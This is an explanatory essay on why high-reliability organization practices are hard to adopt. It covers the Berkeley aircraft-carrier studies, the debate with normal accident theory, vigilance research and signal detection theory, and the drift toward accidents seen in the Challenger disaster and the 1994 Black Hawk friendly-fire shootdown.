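# Why high-reliability organization practices are hard to adopt: chronic wariness and conflict with the parent institution

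## What high-reliability organizations are and what others try to copy

A high-reliability organization (HRO) runs hazardous, complex technology for long periods with far fewer serious failures than would be expected given the hazards. The standard examples, all American, are the crews that launch and land jets on Navy aircraft carriers, the air traffic control system, some nuclear power plants, and the Navy's nuclear submarine service. Managers in hospitals and hazardous industries have spent decades trying to copy them.

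High-reliability organizations are hard to copy for two reasons. The first is that they share a lasting expectation, across the whole workforce, that something may be going wrong unseen. This is usually called chronic wariness or chronic unease, and people find it hard to keep up when the failure they worry about does not happen. The second is that the people who shared this wariness seldom made up a whole organization. They formed a reliability subculture, a group whose norms, training and rewards put avoiding failure above other goals. The group sat inside a parent institution, such as a navy or a utility, that funded and commanded it and often wanted something else, such as lower costs or more flights. Anyone who copies the practices has to sustain the wariness through quiet years and protect a group that the rest of the institution may find a nuisance.

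### The Berkeley project

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began the study of such organizations as a class in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley. Karl Weick, an organizational theorist then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they were reacting to a series of disasters with organizational causes, including the Hyatt Regency walkway collapse of 1981 and the Bhopal chemical release of 1984. They looked for organizations that seemed bound to fail but had not, rather than analyzing the failures.

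The sociologist Mathilde Bourrier (2011) explains in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project* that the group decided in advance which organizations qualified, based on what it knew of their records, and never meant to draw a large sample and test it. The group began with the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, the grid and generation departments of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and the peacetime operations of two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, USS Enterprise and USS Carl Vinson. Roberts lists the utility's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon among the first three cases, while Bourrier says it joined later. The project opened with a one-day workshop aboard the Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organizations concluded that they faced the same problems.

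The researchers did not yet know what to ask in a questionnaire, so they went along and watched. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) report on time aboard the two carriers under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. Little of what they saw seemed likely to make a ship safe. Half the officers left each year, and almost the entire crew turned over about every forty months. No manual described how the ship worked as a whole, and probably nobody in the Navy knew every task. The team came to credit the turnover with part of the good record. Because someone was always new, nearly everyone was always teaching, and the crew kept going over details that a settled workforce might have stopped noticing.

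Their article gives error figures for the arresting gear, the cables that catch a landing jet. Four engines brake the cables, and separate teams set each engine by hand for the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft. Crew in two places repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. The Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing in April 1987. Those landings required about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew estimated that the whole US fleet had perhaps six or seven serious errors in twenty years. However, the Navy did not document wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so nobody can tell how many errors the cross-checks caught.

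All of these units were parts of larger organizations. Flight operations are one of a carrier's jobs, alongside navigation, weapons handling, supply and feeding six thousand people, and the carrier belongs to a task force within the Navy. Roberts says that how the units and the bodies around them affected each other was beyond the project's scope, and she concedes that by studying subunits the team may have given a precise answer to the wrong problem. Rochlin and colleagues did see some of this influence. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's workup, the training period before deployment. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the observers judged the risks to people and equipment to be visibly higher. They also noted that a "can-do" service is reluctant to admit until very late that it is not ready.

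### Five processes and three modes

The Berkeley papers were mostly descriptive. In 1999, Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld asked what people in these organizations do from moment to moment to stop small errors from growing into large ones. They named five processes, which many imitators work from, and called the resulting state collective mindfulness.

Preoccupation with failure comes first. It means treating any lapse or near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) as information about the health of the whole system. One example, retold in The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, is a sailor who received a commendation for reporting a lost tool, even though the report grounded every aircraft. On this view, complacency after success is also a failure. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of the same ideas on the Finnish transport agency's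 site, warns that such worry is "not an easy state to sustain".

The carrier studies supply examples of the other four. Reluctance to simplify interpretations means considering several interpretations of a situation and double-checking the convenient one. On a carrier, young officers rotate in with new ideas, old chief petty officers argue for the way that has always worked, and between them they repeatedly scrutinize even the standard operating procedures. Sensitivity to operations means working together to maintain a shared picture of what is happening right now. During a landing, almost everyone involved talks and verifies over several channels at once. Rochlin and colleagues found the chatter incoherent at first, then realized that the experienced crew were hardly listening to it in the ordinary sense, but were waiting for anything that did not fit.

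Commitment to resilience is the capacity to cope with surprises that planning missed. The ship has only one Combat Direction Center, the room from which officers direct the ship in combat. But each task done there has a backup elsewhere on board or in the battle group, because most officers know several other jobs. Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed the fifth process, "underspecification of structures", to "deference to expertise". Whoever has the relevant knowledge makes the decision, whatever their rank. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations if they see a danger. Superiors may later criticize the judgment, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong.

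La Porte and Paula Consolini described something close to that last idea in 1991, with the same people working under three different structures depending on the tempo. In the routine mode, they follow rank and standard procedure, as an outsider would expect of a navy. In the high-tempo mode, when many aircraft are in the air and need to land, authority shifts to those with the skill for the task, and people coordinate much of the work by negotiating quickly as near-equals. In an emergency, the crew takes up roles it has assigned and rehearsed beforehand for particular kinds of trouble. A staff officer suggested to Rochlin and colleagues that these were "overlays" on the formal organization, and many officers changed roles numerous times in a single day.

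The modes are probably harder to copy than the five processes. A manager can quickly write "defer to expertise" into a policy, but switching modes works only if people of different ranks recognize the same moment as the start of high tempo, senior people give up control, and everyone accepts that rank applies again when the tempo drops.

### Perrow's dilemma and Weick's answer

The Berkeley researchers were responding to normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex, in his sense, when its parts can interact in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily understand. It is tightly coupled when a failure in one part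 spreads to the next before people can step in. At Three Mile Island, the operators misunderstood the state of the plant after a small local fault, and a crisis developed before they could correct their mistake. Perrow doubted that backup equipment would help much, since each backup makes the system more complex.

Perrow's theory poses a dilemma about who in an organization should make decisions. Complex systems need local decisions because, when a plant behaves in a way nobody foresaw, the people next to the equipment are the ones likely to notice, and they need the freedom to investigate and improvise. But when a system is tightly coupled, decisions have to be made centrally. There is no time to confer, and one team's improvisation upsets the next team's work, so everyone must carry out prescribed steps without deviation. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both kinds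 of authority at once, and Perrow did not think any organization could provide them.

Weick replied in a 1987 article that an organization can centralize assumptions instead of decisions. If people share assumptions about what matters and what counts as a warning, each can decide alone and still act much as the others would, or as a superior would have ordered. The organization has to instill these assumptions through selection, training and long exposure before it can let people act without asking. Weick gave stories a large role in this. PSNet's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), an abstract of the article from a US patient-safety service, explains that storytelling lets people know their system, its potential errors and how to handle them.

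The team's observations on the carriers fit this well. Sailors pass on lessons through "sea stories" as they rotate from ship to ship. Uniforms, codes of conduct and a private language show sailors how to behave, and those who stray too far soon become outsiders. Rochlin and colleagues thought that formal rank made the informal give-and-take on the flight deck run smoothly. So a sailor who is allowed to halt flight operations has already spent months or years learning what the Navy regards as a reason to halt them. A company that only gives its staff the right to stop work leaves out this long preparation, which is harder to copy.

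Barry Turner had already seen a difficulty with Weick's answer. In a 1978 book on how disasters develop, he offered a caricature in which organizations coordinate by persuading their decision makers to neglect the same kinds of considerations. Shared assumptions that lead everyone to act alike can also make them all miss the same danger.

A second difficulty is that a decision local staff can safely make in one organization may be dangerous in another. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, with Dulac and colleagues (2009), points out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the only decision low-level crew on a carrier can make is to abort a landing. The aircraft then flies off into mostly empty sky. At a busy airport, aborting a landing may not be safe. Pilots there have done so and come too close to another aircraft taking off on a perpendicular runway, which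 neither a pilot nor a single controller was in a position to foresee. On this account, the crew's freedom to decide depends a good deal on the fact that stopping is nearly always harmless on a carrier, and an organization where stopping is hazardous cannot expect the same results from the same rule.

### The dispute over the evidence

The obvious weakness in the evidence is that the researchers picked a handful of organizations because they had done well, then looked for what they had in common. Leveson and colleagues object that this cannot show that the common practices caused the good records, or that those practices would work elsewhere. Showing that would require studying organizations with the same practices and worse records just as closely, which the original project did not do. Roberts concedes the point about selection and says that most later research in the field has the same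 flaw.

Nobody set a threshold for "high" either. Rochlin drew up six criteria in 1993. The organization must stay reliable or lose permission to operate, and it must also deliver the capacity and service that the public expects. It cannot easily trade safety against output at the margin. It is reluctant to learn by trial and error, because the first error may be the last trial. It has to manage complex technology in real time under conditions it can only partly foresee, and outsiders will notice and criticize a lapse almost at once. These criteria describe the demands on an organization and include no numerical limit on accidents, so an organization can still meet them during a very bad year. Paradies (2025), in *Collisions at Sea & Three Lost Aircraft*, a post for a firm that sells accident-investigation methods, asks whether the carrier USS Harry S. Truman is still an HRO. In one deployment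 the ship lost three aircraft, one of them to fire from a cruiser in its own battle group and another to a failed arresting cable, and collided with a merchant vessel. The ship probably still meets Rochlin's criteria, but it is hard to say whether it is highly reliable in the ordinary sense, because nobody has stated how many lost aircraft would rule that out.

Leveson and colleagues also deny that the cases refute Perrow, since some of them were not tightly coupled. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened its coupling. The designers divided the sky into sectors with limited and controlled handovers, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it matters. Rochlin and colleagues had made much the same point in a note to their own article, observing that controllers deliberately keep a wide safety margin through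 rules such as five-mile spacing. Carriers in peacetime also have slack, because officers can delay, divert or cancel flights. If these systems are loosely coupled, Perrow's theory never predicted frequent accidents in them.

The same critique applies almost as strongly to Perrow, and neither camp had measured the property they spent years arguing about. Perrow sorted whole industries by loose definitions. His most dangerous category included nuclear weapons, none of which has detonated by accident, and aircraft, which rarely crash. He admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred coupling partly from the accident records that coupling was supposed to explain.

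The claim that the cases enjoyed unusual conditions is more damaging for imitators. Leveson and colleagues mention nearly complete technical knowledge, slowly changing technology, and a mission in which safety was already the main aim. They overstate the last point when they write that peacetime carrier operations involve no conflict between safety and other goals. Rochlin and colleagues saw more tension between safety and efficiency on the carriers than in any of their other cases, and watched a budget cut raise the risk. Leveson and colleagues' points about knowledge and technology are stronger, because a firm that must release new products to survive cannot take decades to learn its technology thoroughly, as carrier aviation could.

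Their remaining objection is to the word "reliability." Engineers call a component reliable if it meets its specification, but a system can be unsafe even when every component does. In their example, the Mars Polar Lander's legs produced a stray signal as they unfolded, which was expected. The software treated the signal as touchdown, as specified, and shut off the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed although no component had failed. An organization whose members all perform their own tasks dependably can have an accident in the same way if nobody has examined how the tasks interact.

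Defenders reply largely that both critics and admirers have misunderstood the project. The political scientist Scott Sagan had cast the two schools as rivals in a 1993 book on nuclear weapons safety, one optimistic and the other pessimistic. La Porte answered in 1994 that the Berkeley work built on Perrow's rather than competing with it. Perrow rejected this and accused the researchers of growing too close to the people they studied. Rochlin had disliked the label "high-reliability" from early on because it implied a fixed, measured and certified standard. He would have preferred "reliability-seeking", which describes what an organization is trying to do. Bourrier adds that the founders meant the category to be narrow and never counted NASA in it. They were not offering advice either, and Rochlin wrote in 1996 that "making things work better was not the reason for our being there".

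This is a fair defense of what the group claimed, but it offers little support to anyone hoping to copy the results. On this reading, the carriers and control centers show that very low failure rates are possible under demanding conditions. They do not show which practices produced those rates, or whether a hospital that adopts all five processes will lower its own. The label has spread anyway, and Bourrier observes that organizations now want to be HROs and, perhaps more, want others to describe them as HROs. Weick complained in 2012 that the term had become a catchword that implied an organization could move on to other things once it had earned the honor.

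## Why wariness fades when nothing goes wrong

Wariness can fade within an hour or over many years. A person keeping watch alone starts to miss rare signals within half an hour. Over months and years, managers and engineers come to treat a run of good outcomes as evidence of low risk and adjust their practices accordingly. Psychologists have studied the short-term effect in laboratories since the 1940s. Most of the evidence on the slower changes comes from accident investigations, where the investigators already know the outcome when they start.

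### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British airmen used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book, reports that the men were trained and motivated but missed more of the submarines' blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

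In an experiment Mackworth published in 1948, participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one equal step every second (Shalev, 2022, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*). They had to report when the pointer skipped a step, which happened roughly every two minutes. Some worked for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Detection fell after the first 30 minutes and stayed low. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the early drop at about 10 percent, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. The break restored performance completely.

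Mackworth also gave some participants a second display, on which an aircraft seemed to enter a danger zone after an hour, and told them to be on high alert and expect more signals at that point. They detected no more than before. Others waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for the call lowered their performance overall, but they detected many more skips once it came. It is hard to tell whether the encouragement or the interruption helped, though *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, credits the interruption.

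Psychologists call this fall in detection over a watch the vigilance decrement, and many laboratories have reproduced it. In a related effect, the low-prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The effect seems to get much worse when targets are extremely rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

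### Seeing less, or asking for more evidence

An observer may miss a signal because they cannot tell it from the background, or because they noticed something but decided it was not enough to report. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of such judgments from the 1950s, separates these two causes. Signals produce stronger impressions on average than background noise does, but noise sometimes produces a strong impression too. Sensitivity, written d′, is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is how strong an impression must be before the observer reports a signal. If H is the share of signals the observer reports and F is the share of non-signals they wrongly report, then d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve.

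The same rise in misses can come from either source, as these illustrative figures show:

| Observer | d′ | Signals reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of a watch | 2 | 84% | 16% |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 1 | 50% | 16% |

Both of the later observers miss half the signals. The one with lower sensitivity needs rest or a better display. The one with the stricter criterion sees as well as before but has become reluctant to speak up, which looks like good discipline because it produces so few false alarms. A chronically wary organization keeps its criterion lenient and accepts the false alarms. The carrier crews did this by letting any sailor halt flight operations and not punishing those who turned out to be wrong.

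Psychologists have argued since 1963 over whether the vigilance decrement comes from a stricter criterion for reporting a signal or from a loss of sensitivity. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that their participants had become stricter, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague, using a different task, found a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* reports that by 1977 John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, had decided that a stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the decline, and often all of it. It also reports that in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority.

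Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected in 2016 that many modern experiments are too easy to show whether observers have lost sensitivity or only become stricter about what they report. If observers already hardly ever raise a false alarm, their false-alarm rate cannot fall when they become stricter. Only their hits fall, and the formula for sensitivity then shows a loss that never happened. They asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words, and for one group they mixed in names of other creatures as lures. When they analyzed only the responses to targets and lures, people had become stricter but were no worse at telling targets from lures.

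Fraulini and colleagues replied that this argument had serious theoretical and methodological problems. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani used a method that avoids the difficulty and found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, in which people fail to respond. But another team applied the same method to more data and found no loss of sensitivity, with lapses explaining the result instead. The stricter criterion has held up better than the loss of sensitivity, and it matters more for organizations.

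It may not be a symptom of tiredness at all. In 1978, Craig reanalyzed 30 published studies and argued that people begin a watch expecting more signals than there are, then cut back their reports until these roughly match the true rate. On this account, they are learning something correct about their surroundings. Signal detection theory even recommends it up to a point. An observer should say yes when the evidence favors a signal by more than

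((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

to one, where p is the share of cases that contain a signal. If half the cases do and both errors cost the same, any evidence in favor is enough. If one case in a hundred does, the evidence has to favor a signal by more than 99 to one. But if a miss also costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the two factors cancel, and the observer should be as ready to speak up as if signals were common. A watcher learns how rare signals are from every uneventful hour, but may never experience the cost of a miss. So it would not be surprising if people adjusted to the rarity and neglected the cost.

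### Outside the laboratory

These effects may not carry over to professionals doing their ordinary work. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many misses happened because people pressed "absent" by habit after hundreds of empty images and realized a moment too late that they had seen something. The researchers had 20 adults search 1,400 displays for a tool and allowed half of them to correct their previous answer. Those who could not make corrections missed 10% of the tools when these were common and 31% when only 2% of displays contained one. Those who could make corrections missed 4% and 10%, and the remaining effect of rarity was not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect explained misses in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image instead of a few seconds.

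A later study of breast-cancer screening weakens that doubt. Screening in North America finds three or four cancers per thousand women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that when Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested mammography readers on the same cancers in two settings, the readers missed 30% in the clinic, where cancer was rare, and 12% where it was common. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* mentions evidence that trained airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards also miss targets more often when they are rare, and describes the effect as stubborn.

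The most recent work suggests that people miss rare targets largely because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analyzed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the searches, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People who said no had been less accurate, and in most of the analyses mind wandering explained much of the low-prevalence effect. They do not claim that it explains the whole effect, because some of their statistical models fitted almost equally well. They also randomly assigned how rare the target was but could only ask about mind wandering, so they have stronger evidence that it accompanies misses than that it causes them.

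These findings are about individuals watching a screen for minutes or hours. A half-hour break restored the performance of Mackworth's participants, but it is unlikely to restore wariness in an organization. The stricter criterion is most likely to carry over, because people in organizations also learn from experience how often warnings turn out to be real.

### Safety as a non-event

*Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) uses Karl Weick's description of safety as a "dynamic non-event" to explain why wariness is hard to sustain. A safe outcome is a non-event because everybody expected it, so it gives them nothing to notice. It is dynamic because people have to keep making adjustments to produce it. Those who see only the outcome conclude that nothing is happening, and that nothing will happen if they carry on as before. On the aircraft carrier Enterprise, an outsider who saw only the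 safe landings might have concluded that half the people checking the arresting gear were unnecessary.

Reason thinks the danger is greatest where there are many layers of protection. A miner can see the loose rock overhead and will probably stay wary of it, even under a careless employer. In a nuclear plant, alarms, automatic shutdowns and physical barriers separate the operators from the hazard. If one layer fails, the others usually hold, so people may not find out for years. Reason calls the gradual loss of safeguards that can follow "the unrocked boat", a phrase he borrows from Constance Perin, who had used it to describe the largely uneventful years before the Clapham Junction rail disaster. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in Singapore, but the group treasurer later admitted there was always something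 more pressing to do.

During a long quiet period, people may also start to reward something other than safety. In the second half of the nineteenth century, Britain was not at war with any major power, and Royal Navy officers had to find work for sailors who no longer had sails to handle, so they had them polish the ship. Keeping a ship gleaming was a captain's best route to promotion, and crews took the watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they were no longer watertight. A battle or a collision would have exposed the mistake at once, but in most years neither happened.

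Sometimes the record looks clean only because somebody has hidden the failures. Reason quotes the Soviet nuclear engineer Medvedev, who wrote that for 35 years people at Soviet nuclear power stations did not notify each other of accidents. The staff at Chernobyl could not learn from failures they had never heard about, however carefully they reasoned from the experience they had.

Even with honest records, managers learn about safety much more slowly than about performance. Marais (2005) argues in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* that organizations measure performance over the short term but observe safety only indirectly and over the long term. A manager who cuts an inspection sees the saving within a quarter, while any added risk may not show for a decade. The manager can easily take the accident-free years in between as evidence that the inspection was unnecessary.

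### Twenty-four successful flights

NASA's Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986. If the true risk of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 100 on every flight, and each flight was independent of the others, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still have been 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. NASA's record was therefore weak evidence that the risk was any lower than that.

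The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the risk. If the risk per flight is p, the chance of 24 successes is (1 − p)²⁴, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.117. At the usual 95% confidence, the record could therefore rule out a risk above about 12%, or roughly one failure in every eight or nine flights, but nothing lower.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote in a personal appendix to its report that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while some NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The probability of completing 24 flights without a loss is 99.98% at the managers' figure and 79% at the engineers' figure, so the 24 successful flights were only about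 1.27 times as likely if the managers were right. Somebody who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would have given the managers' figure a 56% chance of being right after all 24 flights.

NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss to show with 95% confidence that the risk was at most 1 in 100 per flight, and almost 300,000 to show that it was at most 1 in 100,000. At the 1985 rate of nine missions a year, that would have taken 33 years for the first limit and about 33,000 for the second. A successful flight changes the risk estimate very little, but a loss changes it a great deal, because a loss is a thousand times more likely at a risk of 1 in 100 than at 1 in 100,000. The shuttles eventually made 135 flights, and two ended in disaster, Challenger's and then Columbia's in 2003, a rate of about one in 68.

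The managers could have used a longer record than the shuttle's. Feynman cites a range safety officer who found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Allowing for early mistakes and for special care in choosing and inspecting parts, the officer thought a failure rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be possible, but probably not 1 in 1,000. This estimate was a much better starting point than the 24 shuttle flights that had ended well, and it agreed with the engineers' estimates.

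William Starbuck and Frances Milliken (1988) described three ways people in organizations may interpret a run of successes. They may believe that successes and failures leave the odds unchanged, as in repeated coin tosses. They may believe that success makes the next success less likely because it breeds carelessness, and that failure makes it more likely because people learn from it. Or they may take success as a sign of competence, so that each one makes the next seem more likely. Starbuck and Milliken thought that NASA's managers largely reasoned in this last way. The reasoning has some basis, since teams do get better with practice and organizations usually learn something from their successes.

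Engineers build a margin of safety into a new system because they do not know exactly how it will behave. After enough successes, the margin looks like waste, so somebody trims it to save money or time. The trimmed system usually works too, which seems to justify the next cut. Starbuck and Milliken call this "fine-tuning the odds". Each cut is an experiment on a system in use, and the organization finds the limit only when something breaks.

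If fine-tuning went on at NASA, the calculation above was too generous, because it assumed that all 24 flights carried the same risk. The commission's report describes a change that was meant to improve safety but may have raised the risk. Technicians tested the joints in the shuttle's boosters for leaks by pumping gas into them. For the first nine flights, they used a lower pressure, and inspectors found seal damage in only one of the main joints. From early 1984, the technicians used a higher pressure to make the test more reliable. Six of the next 15 flights came back with seal damage in those joints, perhaps because the higher pressure blew holes in the putty that protected the seals. If so, the earlier successes were weaker evidence about the later flights than they might seem, even though the shuttle looked the same.

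### How damaged seals became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger was lost because a joint in one of its boosters leaked hot gas. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of how NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had handled earlier trouble with the O-rings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which people come to accept a departure from the rules because no harm has followed.

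Vaughan found that engineers and managers mostly followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find managers knowingly breaking them to keep to the launch schedule. Repeatedly, a sign of trouble appeared, people formally acknowledged that the risk had increased, the engineers reviewed the evidence, they formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Each acceptance became part of the background for the next review.

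The sequence began before the first flight, with a 1977 test in which pressure inside a booster pushed the joint slightly open. The designers had expected the pressure to press it closed. Some engineers at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center in charge of the boosters, objected to the design. After further tests and some changes, including thicker O-rings, engineers at both organizations agreed the joint was safe enough to fly.

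On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned about a twentieth of an inch off a primary O-ring. The design did not allow for any erosion. The engineers blamed flaws in the protective putty, changed how technicians applied it, and judged the joint to be an acceptable risk. Late in 1982, NASA stopped counting the backup O-ring as a dependable second seal, because it might not work once the joint had opened. This put the joint in the most serious category, for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and NASA issued a waiver so that flights could continue.

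Erosion came back in early 1984, and this time the engineers had a way to judge it. They calculated that the gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring, and a laboratory test had shown that an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. They could now expect erosion, measure it after each flight, and call it acceptable if it stayed within the limit. Feynman objected strongly to this kind of reasoning. NASA had claimed a safety factor of three when an O-ring had eroded a third of the way through. He compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The designer never meant the beam to crack, so the crack is evidence that something is wrong, not that the bridge has a safety factor of three.

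In January 1985, a shuttle flew after unusually cold weather in Florida, with its booster joints at about 53°F. Gas got past a primary O-ring and left blackened grease between the two seals. Thiokol's engineers told NASA that cold had probably made this more likely, but that the condition was still acceptable. That April, a primary O-ring in another kind of joint, at the booster's nozzle, eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the backup was damaged too. NASA imposed a formal restriction on further launches, but the manager of the booster project waived it for every flight that followed.

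On the evening of January 27, 1986, with temperatures well below freezing in the forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. Managers at Marshall challenged them. The engineers' case was weak by the standards everyone had been using, because gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers asked for time to confer privately, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. The joint failed the next morning, and all seven crew members died.

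The data for a better argument existed, but the engineers had compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, and among those, damage showed no clear pattern with temperature. The presidential commission later added the undamaged flights. O-rings had heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been only about 1 in 300. People had been treating the undamaged flights as reassurance when they should have been comparing them with the damaged ones.

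Vaughan's account explains how conscientious people can accept, through a series of small decisions, something that outsiders later find astonishing. The signals also came one at a time, mixed with reassuring results, and senior officials saw only summaries of the engineering. The account explains less well why some people remained alarmed. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a July 1985 memo that an O-ring failure could kill people, and he argued against the launch the evening before. NASA and Thiokol had wary people, but those people had to argue within the official procedure for deciding which risks were acceptable, and deviance had become normal in that procedure.

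### Drift toward an unseen boundary

The O-ring decisions were made in meetings and documented, but many organizations become less safe without any such decision. In 1997, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a model of how this happens. He described the possible ways of running an operation as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the operation costs too much and the organization fails financially. Beyond the second, the work is more than people will put up with. Beyond the third, the safety boundary, an accident becomes likely.

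People move around in this space every day as they try different ways of doing their jobs. Rasmussen compared this to particles jostling at random in a fluid. But two steady pressures bias the movement toward the safety boundary. Managers push it away from financial failure, and workers look for easier ways to do things, which takes them away from overwork. People can tell when their organization is getting close to bankruptcy or when they are getting close to exhaustion, but they usually cannot tell when they are getting close to an accident. In a well-protected system, a crew that skips a check sees no effect because the other protections hold. How close the crew is to danger also depends on whether other crews have been skipping checks, which it may have no way of knowing.

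This would explain why investigators so often find that everyone involved was behaving normally. Each local change saves time or money and is harmless as long as the other protections remain. Rasmussen saw little use in looking for the person who made the final error, because some other routine variation would probably have set off the accident eventually.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer turned organizational scholar, described a similar process in *Friendly Fire* (2000). On April 14, 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, while an American radar aircraft was controlling the area. Snook found "practical drift", in which people slowly move away from written procedures, rather than any single failure large enough to explain the shootdown.

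Planners had written detailed rules to keep aircraft from different services apart. During three largely quiet years, each group adapted those rules to its own work. The Army helicopters routinely entered the zone before the fighters had swept it, though the fighter pilots expected to be the first aircraft there. The helicopters also stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters and used an identification code that was wrong for that area. Each practice made sense to the people following it, and these differences did not matter for a long time because the groups seldom had to depend on each other. On the day of the accident they did have to, and each group relied on the others to follow written rules that it no longer fully followed itself.

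Rasmussen and Snook add that the habits of separate groups can combine into a risk that no group sees. At NASA, a group of people repeatedly looked at the O-ring problem and accepted it. The crews in Iraq could not have accepted the combined risk because none of them knew about it. Wariness within each group would not have been enough without someone watching how the groups' habits interacted.

The evidence on drift has the opposite weakness from the Berkeley project's. The Berkeley researchers studied organizations that had done well, whereas researchers on drift mostly begin with an accident and trace the departures from procedure that preceded it. They will nearly always find some, because people depart from written procedures in almost every workplace. Nobody has counted how many organizations drifted just as far without an accident, so it is hard to say how much drift raises the risk.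 Some drift is surely beneficial, since written procedures can be wrong or out of date, and the carrier crews that Rochlin and colleagues admired constantly questioned theirs.

### When a safe record is good evidence

A long safe record can be good evidence that a risk is low. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the risk is roughly 3/n, as long as n is large. The aircraft carrier Enterprise had 250,000 arrested landings without losing an aircraft to a recorded setting error, which limits the risk of such a loss to about 1 in 83,000 per landing if conditions stayed much the same. That is nearly enough experience to support the kind of figure that NASA's managers had claimed for the shuttle after 24 flights. The shuttle's record was far too short to support that figure, although people can be just as confident after 24 safe flights as after 250,000 safe landings.

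It helps to estimate how many failures would have occurred by now if the risk were as high as the worriers fear. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the expected number of losses in 24 shuttle flights was 0.24, so having none was unsurprising. If the expected number is three or more and there have been none, the worriers should probably lower their estimate of the risk. Organizations with rare and catastrophic hazards will seldom operate long enough to expect three failures, so they have to rely on other evidence, such as tests of individual parts, the records of similar systems, and near misses.

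Near misses are also why two identical safety records can mean different things. On seven of the 24 shuttle flights, heat had damaged O-rings in the boosters' main joints. Someone who counted only lost shuttles would have recorded 24 successes and missed most of what could be learned from the flights. But a near miss may show either that the protections worked, as NASA's engineers believed when the backup O-ring held, or that the system came close to disaster. To tell which, people have to understand why the damage stopped where it did, and if they cannot explain that, they should not count the near miss as a success.

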